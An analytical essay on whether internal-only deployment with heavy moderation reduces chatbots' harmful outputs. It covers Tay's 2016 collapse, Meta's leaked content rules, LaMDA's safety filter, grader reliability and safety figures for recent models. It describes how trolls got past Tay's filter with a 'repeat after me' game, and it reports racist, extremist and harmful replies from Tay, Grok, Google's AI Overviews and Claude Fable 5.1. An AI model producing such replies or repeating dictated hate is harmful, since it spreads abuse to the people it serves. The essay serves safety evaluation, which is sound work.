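# Can Internal-Only Deployment with Heavy Moderation Reduce a Chatbot's Harmful Outputs Before Public Release?

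## The proposal, its parts and the failure of Tay in 2016

In internal-only deployment with heavy moderation, only a company's employees can use a new chatbot, in ordinary work or conversation, and the company blocks harmful replies as strictly as it can. The company releases the chatbot to the public once harmful replies, such as racist or hateful ones, have become rare. This plan assumes that private testing can reveal how a chatbot will behave in public. The best-known case against that assumption is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft tested, released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later because it posted racist tweets.

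Tay had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and a stock of slang, jokes and games. Microsoft wanted to study how people converse with such a program. The blogger Neville Hobson, citing the company's description, reported that the team built Tay mainly from public data that it had anonymised, cleaned and filtered, and added material by improvisational comedians. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised after the launch in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive user studies with diverse groups, stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, and invited a broader public only once it felt comfortable with the results. Lee gave no figures and did not say whether the people in the studies were employees.

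### What the testing missed

Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets, according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016). Some praised Hitler or declared hatred of Jews, and Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst.

Much of the damage came through a game in which a user told Tay to repeat a sentence and Tay posted it. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes a user who first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues, but it complied when the same user switched to "repeat after me". Tay's protection worked against the direct attempt, but it apparently covered only the sentences Tay composed, not the ones it copied. A second game had a similar weakness. Tay would circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, and users sent it pictures of Hitler. Neither game looks dangerous to a tester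 who wants a pleasant chat, and Lee described the stress tests as meant to make talking to Tay "a positive experience".

The abuse also spread in a way that a small group of testers cannot easily imitate. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) traced part of it to /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and quoted Microsoft's complaint of "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Neff and Nagy recount that users of 4chan and a similar forum, 8chan, shared screenshots and explained how to use the repeat function. A weakness that one tester in a thousand finds in a private trial appears in the log as one bad reply, but the same discovery on a public forum can produce thousands within hours.

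It is still unclear how much Tay learned from the abuse rather than merely repeating it. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, hold that Tay added the dictated phrases to its vocabulary and had no filter to decide which messages it should learn from. BuzzFeed News gave much the same account. Tay's design would have allowed this, since it could store conversations, search them for similar situations and rank the possible answers. But Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said the extent of the learning was unclear and pointed out that many of the remarks came from direct goading. The tweets clearly show Tay copying users, but its learning from them is inferred from its design and from Microsoft's slogan that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it.

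Copying cannot explain all of Tay's offensive tweets, though. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A program that stitches together phrases from public text could have produced that tweet without learning anything from trolls. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study, gives a worse example: a user suggested that Jews were probably behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Tay soon posted the claim as fact.

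Microsoft had a better reason for confidence in Tay than its own stress tests. Tay grew out of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China that had 20 million registered users and had held more than 10 billion conversations by 2016. Neff and Nagy call the two bots' code functionally similar, yet XiaoIce had caused no comparable trouble. XiaoIce's use in China was a far larger trial than any company could run among its staff, and it did not predict what happened on Twitter. The language, platform and users all differed, and nobody can say with confidence which difference mattered most. Rivas and colleagues place much of the blame on Twitter, whose chief executive had admitted a year earlier that the company dealt poorly with abuse.

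Lee blamed a "critical oversight" without saying what the team had overlooked. He concluded that Microsoft would close the technical holes it could, but could not fully predict how people would misuse a chatbot "without learning from mistakes", which amounts to a case for some learning in public. One critic, the game designer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted at another user's prompting, wrote that a design team has failed if it does not ask how someone could use its product to hurt people. Quinn seems to be right at least about "repeat after me", which an employee told to make Tay post something vile would probably have found in an afternoon. Tay is therefore rather weak evidence that only the public can find such failures, and stronger evidence that friendly testers do not find them.

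A week after the shutdown, the team accidentally put Tay back online while testing it. Tay repeatedly posted the same complaint about users being too fast, which reached more than 200,000 feeds, according to Rivas and colleagues. A private trial also depends on preventing accidental releases like this one.

### How present chatbots learn, and why they can produce racist replies

Microsoft designed Tay to keep learning from users while it was live, which current chatbots normally do not do. According to *A Microsoft criou uma IA em 2016* (2026), a feature in the Brazilian magazine Exame, developers now train chatbots on selected data instead of open interactions. They normally leave the trained model unchanged while the public uses it, so abuse from one user does not retrain the model that answers the next. What a user types still affects later replies in that conversation, and a developer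 may use stored conversations to train the next version. This helps the proposal because a test result for a fixed model stays valid for longer than one for Tay could have. It also means that racist replies from current chatbots must mostly have a cause other than live learning from users.

That origin is largely the training text. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the general method. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and when the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. For text, the basic task is to predict the next word (or piece of a word). If the model gave the true next word a probability *p*, its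 penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training changes the weights to reduce the total penalty over all the text. To write a reply, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the conversation so far, and repeats the process.

That penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is decent, so on a racist forum thread the model does better by predicting the slur than by predicting something kinder. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) estimated how much harmful text there is to learn from. They sorted pages from three large web collections into safe pages, "topical" pages that discuss a harmful subject neutrally, such as a history of riots, and toxic pages that promote harm. Toxic pages made up 2.1 to 4.1 per cent. The team also gave several language models open-ended prompts, including seemingly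 harmless ones, and found harmful content in 26.7 per cent of 10,376 outputs. The prompts centred on sensitive subjects, and the count included misinformation, sexual content, crime and self-harm as well as hate, so the rate is not a forecast for any product.

An AI system can give a racist reply without using a slur and without anyone attacking it. In August 2026 Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results, responded to the search "I'm alone with an African" with advice on locking the door and calling emergency services. After a Reddit user noticed the pattern, Tangermann and Christian (2026) ran the searches themselves and, in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reported similar advice about people from numerous countries, including India. The wording resembles a stock safety message, so the cause may be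 a protective rule triggered by the wrong cue rather than hateful training text. Google's employees could have found this failure by typing one short sentence, but only if one of them had thought to try it.

### Where a developer can intervene

Any step that prevents or blocks harmful replies is a moderation layer, and the earliest one is the choice of training data. A developer can remove toxic pages before training starts, but only those that a filter recognises. The filter that Mendu and colleagues built caught 88 per cent of toxic sexual pages in their test set, but only 44 per cent of pages that promoted hate or violence. Most of the pages it wrongly marked as toxic were plain reports of hateful or violent incidents, which share much of their vocabulary with pages that promote hate or violence.

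Safety fine-tuning is further training, done after the main training, on examples or ratings that favour harmless replies. In a common version, people or another model compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This changes how the model tends to reply but doesn't reliably erase what it learned before.

The developer can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Tufekci (2025), in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, argues that such instructions only nudge a model and cannot control it. Her example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Shortly before, xAI had added an instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims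 if they were well substantiated. Earlier that year, another changed instruction had led Grok to bring up an invented genocide of white South Africans, whatever the topic. Tufekci is probably right that no instruction can reliably control a model, but the Grok cases suggest that a careless one can greatly change its behavior. The proposed internal trial would therefore test a model together with its instructions, and the results may no longer hold once somebody edits them.

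The remaining layer is a classifier, a second model, separate from the chatbot, that scores each message or reply for harm. The developer blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more of the harmful replies but also more of the harmless ones (false alarms).

Developers combine these layers because each one lets some harmful outputs through. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this practice defence-in-depth and extends it to monitoring after release. Combining layers makes attacks harder, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Tay had cleaned data and a filter, but users bypassed both with the copying game.

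### Kinds of testing, and three separate claims

Internal-only deployment is easy to confuse with other tests that companies run before release. In benchmark testing, the developer sends the model a fixed list of prompts and grades the replies. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, but it covers only what whoever wrote the list thought of. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output, so the results show what a determined attacker can get but reveal little about ordinary use. In an internal-only deployment, employees mostly use the chatbot for their own purposes, as Google's staff did with its conversational model LaMDA, and encounter failures as they do so. A company can also ask these employees to attack the chatbot, but it should count the two kinds of conversation separately. Limited outside access admits a chosen group of customers or volunteers,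 so the deployment is no longer internal.

All of these happen before general release, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap": performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Whether internal-only deployment narrows that gap depends on three claims that its supporters tend to make in one breath:

1. Moderation lowers the harmful-output rate, which is the share of replies that count as harmful under a stated rule, on a stated set of conversations.
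2. Internal use finds failures that would otherwise reach the public.
3. Internal results predict the public rate, meaning the harmful-output rate in conversations with the public after release.

Each part needs its own test. To test the first, a developer can run the same conversations with and without a given moderation layer and compare the rates of harmful outputs. Testing the second requires a record of what employees found, and some reason to think that earlier tests had missed it and that outsiders would have run into it. To test the third, the developer has to write down an internal rate before release and compare it with the rate afterwards.

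Tay's refusal of the direct antisemitic prompt slightly supports the first of the three claims. Tay offers almost no evidence on the second, because Microsoft published no list of the faults that its studies had caught. Faults that a company repairs in private don't reach the news, so famous failures make internal testing look less effective than it is. Tay is strong evidence against the third claim, since Microsoft was comfortable with what it saw before the launch but had to withdraw the bot within a day.

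The third claim can fail even when the first two hold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose moderation has reduced harmful replies to 1 in 100 for adversarial users, meaning those who try to provoke such replies or send abuse, and to 1 in 100,000 for everyone else. If 1 in 1,000 messages from employees is adversarial, the chatbot gives them about 2 harmful replies per 100,000. If 1 in 20 messages from the public is adversarial, the same chatbot gives the public about 51 per 100,000. A team that used the internal rate to predict the public rate would underestimate it by a factor of about 25.

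## Deciding what counts as a harmful reply and how to count it

A figure such as 51 harmful replies per 100,000 depends on choices the developer makes before counting. The developer has to write down which kinds of reply are harmful, decide whether to count replies, conversations or users, and choose which conversations to include. It also has to appoint graders, the people or models that decide whether a reply is harmful, and settle what happens when they disagree. Any of these choices can change the rate severalfold, even if the chatbot stays the same.

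### Categories, and policies that permit harm

Most policies start with a list of categories. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political statements and breaches of house rules, such as promoting a brand. Under that list, praising a shoe brand and inciting people against an ethnic group both make a conversation unsafe, so a developer worried about racism needs to count it separately. A short list can leave out harms. OpenAI's moderation classifier, for example, has no category for misinformation. When Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared it with human judgements of 1,040 replies, it missed 35 harmful ones, 23 of which answered requests for misinformation. A category limited to slurs and insults would likewise miss a model that suggests lower-prestige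 jobs for speakers of African American English.

A policy can also permit harm outright. In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters disclosed Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Its examples of acceptable replies included a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people".

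The standards also allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. It was allowed to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. Meta did not comment on the example about race, and Stone said it had not revised the other passages Reuters had raised. Several departments approved these examples, so a mistake seems unlikely, although some approvers may not have read every page of such a long document. There was also pressure to loosen the rules. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had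 complained to product managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring, according to two people familiar with the meetings.

Graders applying these standards in an internal trial would have passed the racist paragraph. The team could have reported a harmful-reply rate of zero, and collecting more conversations or grading them more carefully would not have exposed the problem, because the rule itself was wrong.

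Meta's later rules for users under 18 show how much a revision can change the count. According to Mother Jones' *Leaked docs reveal Meta's crackdown on access to abortion info* (2026), from September 2025 the company prohibited content that describes or endorses sensual acts, as well as advice on sexual health, including contraception and consent. A reply that recommends condoms to a 16-year-old now counts as a violation, and a refusal counts as safe. Violation rates from before and after the revision are therefore not comparable, and outsiders would not know the rules had changed unless the company published its policy or someone leaked it.

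### The unit and the mix of conversations

A hypothetical trial shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose 100 employees each hold 10 conversations with a chatbot, and the chatbot gives 10 replies in each, for a total of 1,000 conversations and 10,000 replies. The employees want ordinary help in 900 conversations and try to provoke the chatbot in the other 100. Graders find 9 harmful replies in the ordinary conversations, each in a different one, and 41 in the provocative conversations, spread across 21 of them. Fifteen employees receive at least one harmful reply.

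The developer can truthfully report that 0.5 per cent of replies were harmful, that 3 per cent of conversations contained a harmful reply, or that 15 per cent of users received one. Converting one of these figures into another requires the log, because harmful replies cluster. If the 50 harmful replies had been spread at random across conversations, about 49 conversations would have contained one, instead of 30. The share of users who receive a harmful reply also grows with time. If each ordinary conversation carries an independent 1 per cent risk, someone who holds 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving at least one harmful reply, or about 63 per cent.

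The mix of conversations matters even more. In the table, the chatbot's behaviour in each kind of conversation stays fixed, and only the number of conversations of each kind changes.

| Ordinary conversations | Provocative conversations | Harmful replies | Share of replies | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 14 | 0.14% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 500 | 500 | 210 | 2.1% | 11% |
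| 0 | 1,000 | 410 | 4.1% | 21% |

The highest percentage is 150 times the lowest, though all of them describe the same chatbot. A developer can fix this by publishing a separate rate for each kind of conversation. If a share *a* of the public's conversations is provocative, the expected share of harmful replies is 4.1*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) per cent, and a reader who doubts the developer's guess about *a* can substitute another.

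Published research mostly concerns the bottom row. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, was the most popular test set in the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use such sets, and concluded that the field tends to overlook who the user is, the setting, and what develops over several turns. For example, testing a chatbot with hostile one-line requests reveals little about how it would respond to a lonely teenager who chats every night.

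The developer must also decide how much of the conversation the grader sees. A grader who sees only the reply can miss harm. Google's advice to lock the door, for example, looks sensible without the search that prompted it. Such a grader can also flag harmless replies. OpenAI's classifier, which scored replies without the request, flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. *DICES Dataset* had raters judge only the chatbot's last reply but let them read everything before it, which seems better.

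### Human graders

People's judgments of what is racist vary with their own beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism, and to fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearing that insulted no group. The higher participants scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The more strongly participants believed that hate speech does serious harm, the more racist they found these posts (0.53). Participants' race mattered less. On average, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white participants rated them 3.59.

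In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, a setup closer to how companies label data. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings were weaker but in the same direction, and conservative raters were more likely to call posts in African American English racist. Sap and colleagues wanted personal impressions and did not define toxicity, so a detailed policy would probably reduce these differences between raters. Still, graders recruited from a company's own staff bring whatever beliefs are common there.

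Raters still often disagree when the questions are more specific. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity to rate 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke Google's chatbot LaMDA. Each person rated every conversation, and the researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation. In-house safety experts rated the same conversations and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 per cent of them. In 30 per cent, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe, and in the other 4 per cent, the experts said safe and the majority said unsafe. Using the majority's ratings instead of the experts' would therefore have lowered the measured rate of unsafe conversations by 26 percentage points.

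It isn't obvious whether a developer should believe the experts or the raters. The experts write the guidelines and probably recognise coded insults that others miss, while the raters are more like the people who will use the product. Users can also grade replies by flagging them, but user flags and raters' judgements differed for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022.

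### Model graders

The median rater in the DICES study took two minutes per conversation. At that pace, having three raters grade each of 1,000 conversations would take 100 hours of work in total, so developers hand most of the grading to language models. The models are quick and cheap, but in several recent tests they were unreliable on the replies that are hard to judge.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers attacked four openly available models and used an automated grader to flag harmful outputs. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged outputs and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22 per cent. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other automated graders did barely better than chance. Graders would do better in practice, because this sample left out the plain refusals that any grader gets right. A full log from an internal trial would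 contain mostly easy cases, but the few doubtful ones would largely determine the measured rate of harmful replies.

A grader's mistakes matter more when harmful replies are rare. Let *h* be the true share of harmful replies, *s* the share of harmful replies that the grader catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then *sh* + *f*(1 − *h*). Suppose 0.1 per cent of replies are harmful, and the grader catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The measured rate is about 1.08 per cent, more than ten times the true rate, and only about 7 per cent of the flagged replies are harmful. If people recheck every flagged reply, the measured rate falls to 0.08 per cent, which is slightly too low because nobody rechecks the harmful replies that the grader missed.

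The share of harmful replies that a grader catches also depends on the style of the replies and the kind of harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by as much as 24 percentage points. A developer that retrains its chatbot to sound more courteous might therefore see the measured rate fall without any fall in harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), graders recognise explicit material such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

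A model used as a grader may not apply the policy it is given. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* by having 13 models classify users' requests as safe or unsafe under altered policies. One version declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A stricter version forbade even neutral questions about the listed subjects. On a multilingual set of requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15 per cent of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5 per cent. They were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, which suggests that they mostly applied standards absorbed in training.

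The graders were able to follow the instructions. Most made no mistakes when the policy forbade only ball sports, and they followed the altered policies more than twice as well when Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2". This relabelling is an easy partial fix. Without it, a developer that gives a grader its own policy may get a rate of harmful replies based on some other company's policy. In Meta's case this could even have helped, since a grader that didn't follow the written rules might have flagged the racist paragraph they allowed.

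Graders also use different criteria for a successful attack. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated graders on the same replies from two older Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, after an attack that adds machine-generated text to each harmful request. The success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the grader. Llama-2 was rated more vulnerable by one grader and Llama-3 by another, while the human labels showed little difference between them.

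Some of this was error, but some reflected disagreement about whether to count the model's obedience or the likely damage. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two treated it as parody. The story could count as a successful attack if the test is whether the model did as it was told, but not if the test is whether the story could hurt anyone. Few researchers say which test they mean. Only 5 of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

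### Combining the judgements

When graders disagree, the developer needs a rule for turning their answers into one verdict, as Google had for LaMDA. If a third of all possible raters would call a reply unsafe, and three raters chosen at random grade it, a rule that requires only one unsafe vote will count it as harmful with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70 per cent. A majority rule lowers this to 26 per cent, and a unanimity rule to 4 per cent. The one-vote rule suits a search for faults, because a single objection may reveal something the other raters missed. A developer estimating a rate would do better to publish the full distribution of votes, so that readers can see how many replies had close votes.

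Developers also have to decide how to turn a single grader's answers into a verdict. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions, which made 33 per cent of all ratings unsafe. When graders score harm from 1 to 5, the developer has to choose a cutoff. Using one model grader's scores, Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6 per cent when they counted scores of 3 and above as harmful, and 1.3 per cent when they counted only scores of 5. A developer that sets the cutoff after seeing the scores can therefore choose which rate to report.

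Adding more model graders may not settle doubtful cases, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that agreement among graders did not reliably mean they were right. On several kinds of request, the graders were almost unanimous but contradicted the human labels, presumably because they share the same blind spots. Even a small number of human labels can be good enough to check a grader against. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the grader that best matched the human labels was a single model, GPT-4o, with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer. It scored 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, although one person had supplied all the labels. A developer can run the same check on its own log if people label a random sample of both the replies the grader passed and those it flagged.

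## Building the moderation layers and measuring what they remove

Once a developer has a written policy and a grader it trusts, it can compare the rates of harmful output with and without each moderation layer. Companies rarely publish that comparison. They tend to add several layers at once and report the total improvement, which makes it hard to tell which layers caused it.

### Filtering the training data

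If a developer removes a racist page before training, the model isn't trained to predict the slurs on it. Later moderation layers can only discourage or block what the model has already learned.

Developers of large chatbots seldom measure how much such filtering reduces harmful replies, because a fair comparison means training the same model twice, once on the filtered text and once on the raw text. Google needed almost 58 days and 1,024 specialised chips to train the largest version of its conversational model LaMDA once, as Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA*. The system card, a developer's published report on testing a new model, usually mentions the filter only briefly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 lists classification among the company's data-cleaning methods, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions a filtering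 pipeline that reduces personal information. Neither company's account of its training data states how many harmful replies the filter prevented.

The filter that Mendu and colleagues built recognised only 44 per cent of pages that promoted hate or violence. LaMDA's training collection held almost 3 billion documents. If 1 per cent of a collection that size promoted hate, a filter of that quality would leave about 17 million hateful documents, surely enough for a model to learn every common slur and stereotype.

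Thoppilan and colleagues point out that a model can learn a biased pattern from text in which no single example breaks a rule. For instance, it might rarely mention women as chief executives in conversations about management. A filter that checks one page at a time cannot detect this pattern, and neither can a classifier that checks one reply at a time.

### How Google built LaMDA's safety filter

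LaMDA dates from 2022 and is no longer a current product, but Google described its safety work in unusual detail. The team began with three groups of rules. The first covered harm, such as violent content and medical advice. The second covered unjust treatment of people, including slurs, comparisons of people to animals or disease, and claims that one group is less intelligent than another. (The racist paragraph that Meta's standards allowed would have broken the rule against such claims.) The third covered misinformation and divisive opinions.

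People then held 8,000 conversations, totaling 48,000 turns, with LaMDA while it had no safety filter. Thoppilan and colleagues mostly call the participants crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks), but some were Google employees. Some sessions called for natural conversation on any topic and others for sensitive subjects. In the adversarial sessions, participants tried on every turn to provoke a reply that broke the rules.

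Three crowdworkers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether each reply violated each objective. A reply counted as safe if at least two answered "no" on every objective. Of 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe, so about 14 per cent were not. Raters marked 2,560 replies, or 5 per cent, for bias, the category that includes racism.

The rule can pass a reply that every rater thought unsafe. If one rater objects to the reply as harmful, another as biased and the third as misinformation, each objective still has two "no" votes, so the reply passes. This was probably rare, but racist pseudo-science about disease could plausibly split raters this way.

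The team next trained LaMDA to predict the ratings. Each training example contained the conversation so far, the reply, the label "unsafe" and a rating of 0 or 1, and the training penalty applied only to the rating. LaMDA could then write a reply and, by processing a few more words, estimate the probability that raters would find it unsafe.

In use, LaMDA generated several candidate replies to each message and discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by this score:

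3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimated probability that raters would describe the reply that way. The user saw only the top candidate. LaMDA could replace a bad reply with the next acceptable candidate, whereas an ordinary output classifier replaces it with a refusal.

The team also used the trained model to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, then fine-tuned LaMDA on 800,000 that scored well for safety and quality. LaMDA therefore combined a data filter, fine-tuning and an output classifier, all based on the same ratings.

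### What the filter achieved

For the test, the team set aside 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations, had each version of the model write the next reply, and applied the same two-of-three rule. The table converts the published safety scores into shares of unsafe replies. Size is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights.

| Size | Before fine-tuning | Finished LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
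| 2 billion | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| 8 billion | 12.5% | 6.5% |
| 137 billion | 12.0% | 4.8% |

At the largest model size, the safety work cut unsafe replies from about 175 to about 70, a reduction of 60 per cent. Scale alone did much less, with a model almost 70 times larger giving only a fifth fewer unsafe replies. The smallest model with the safety work gave fewer unsafe replies than the largest without it. This is consistent with how such models learn, since a larger model predicts its training text better, and that text contains both safe and unsafe replies. Thoppilan and colleagues' scores only weakly support their claim that scale combined with fine-tuning improves safety significantly, because the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 2-billion one.

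The 60 per cent reduction reflects all the changes together. Most of it came with the quality and safety training, which brought the rate down to 5.4 per cent. The rate fell another 0.6 points when the team taught LaMDA to look up facts, but that is only about nine replies and may be chance. To produce the entire improvement by itself, the filter would have had to catch roughly two-thirds of the unsafe candidates, which would be useful but would still let about a third through.

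The reduction would probably have been smaller on unfamiliar provocations, because the test messages came from the same collection effort as the training messages and raters judged the replies by the same rules. Thoppilan and colleagues also tried LaMDA on sensitive prompts from earlier research, where its average automated toxicity score fell by about a quarter, from 0.19 to 0.14. This reduction was smaller, as one would expect, though it is not strictly comparable with the first, which was in the share of unsafe replies.

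The published examples are mixed too. When asked whether one skin colour is better, the model without safety training produced a stream of profanity, while the finished LaMDA answered that colour has nothing to do with it. But when asked for help with depression, the earlier model eventually suggested calling a friend and seeing a psychiatrist, while the finished one recommended stand-up comedy, after which "you will forget about it". In another reply, the finished LaMDA claimed to have told a girl at school that her hair looked like a Brillo pad, a familiar taunt against Black girls. The reply included an apology, which may have been enough to get it past a filter trained on average ratings.

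Thoppilan and colleagues found that most participants could find common problems but not rare ones. A filter trained on testers' discoveries learns mainly the kinds of failure they thought to provoke. If employees in an internal trial supply most of the training examples and also test the filter, it will look best on the attacks that employees think of.

### Training the model to prefer harmless replies

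LaMDA relied heavily on discarding bad candidates, while later developers put more effort into making the model less likely to write them. OpenAI's GPT-4 is the best-known early example. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI finished the main training in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023, after months of testing and adjustment. OpenAI fine-tuned the model on people's preferences between replies and also had a version of GPT-4 score replies against a written rubric during training. The model earned a reward for refusing harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones, so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

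OpenAI reported that GPT-4 complied with requests for disallowed content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of sentence openings taken from the web, the share of toxic continuations fell from 6.48 to 0.73 per cent, a reduction of 89 per cent. These reductions are larger than LaMDA's, but GPT-4 was also more capable than GPT-3.5 and had different training data, so fine-tuning cannot explain all of the improvement. OpenAI acknowledged that determined users could still get around the training.

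Fine-tuning can also get worse from one version to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on single messages that were harmful or clearly violated its usage policy, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without standing instructions, the model gave a harmful reply to 5.33 per cent of them, compared with 3.06 per cent for the earlier Fable 5. Fable 5.1 also did worse than Opus 5, another recent Claude model. Messages about illegal drugs accounted for most of that gap, and those about disordered eating and targeted violence contributed less.

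The typical failure was a partial refusal. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. A developer that only checks whether a reply starts with a refusal would miss these failures. Anthropic deliberately grades these tests strictly, and many of the flagged replies discouraged drug use, so a more permissive policy on harm reduction would produce a lower failure rate.

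The model showed more weaknesses in long conversations. Anthropic's policy experts saw it help before establishing what a user wanted, and sometimes give in after refusing. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. This finding is the closest to hateful output, and it suggests that testing with only single hostile questions would overestimate the effect of fine-tuning.

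### Standing instructions

Tufekci objected that system prompts only nudge a model, and Anthropic's results show how large that nudge can be. Anthropic ran the same harmful messages through its models twice, once with no system prompt and once with the one it uses on its consumer site, claude.ai. The classifiers and monitoring that protect the public product were off both times, so the comparison comes close to isolating the system prompt's effect.

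| Model | Harmful replies without instructions | With claude.ai's instructions | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 91% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 85% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 76% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 60% |

Fable 5.1 had the worst rate without instructions and practically the best with them. The instructions raised its refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects only from zero to 0.34 per cent on this test.

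The benefit of the instructions varied much more by topic in long conversations, in which another Claude model played a user who gradually steered towards harm. The share of conversations in which Fable 5.1 behaved inappropriately at some point fell from 40 to 6 per cent for suicide and self-harm, and from 16 per cent to zero for child safety. For elections it went from 10 to 12 per cent, a change well within the margin of error. A developer therefore cannot assume that a prompt that works for one kind of harm will work for another.

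Instructions are attractive because a developer can change them within hours without retraining the model. Shortly before Fable 5.1 launched, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that it sometimes endorsed self-harm as a way of coping. The company added instructions against this, which partly fixed the problem. With the previous generation, it had also largely dealt with weaknesses in self-harm and child safety by updating the system prompt, and had promised to address them in training later.

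The drawback of this convenience is that the protection doesn't carry over to other products that use the model. A business that builds its own product on Fable 5.1 starts without claude.ai's instructions, and Anthropic encourages these customers to write similar ones. Employees who use the model through a programming tool with a different prompt would also be testing a different system from the public one.

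Users can also try to override the instructions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.99 per cent of such attempts in its automated tests, but OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning it is now too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. The test also does not cover the cause of the Grok failures, in which Grok's own developer changed the instructions.

### Classifiers on messages and replies

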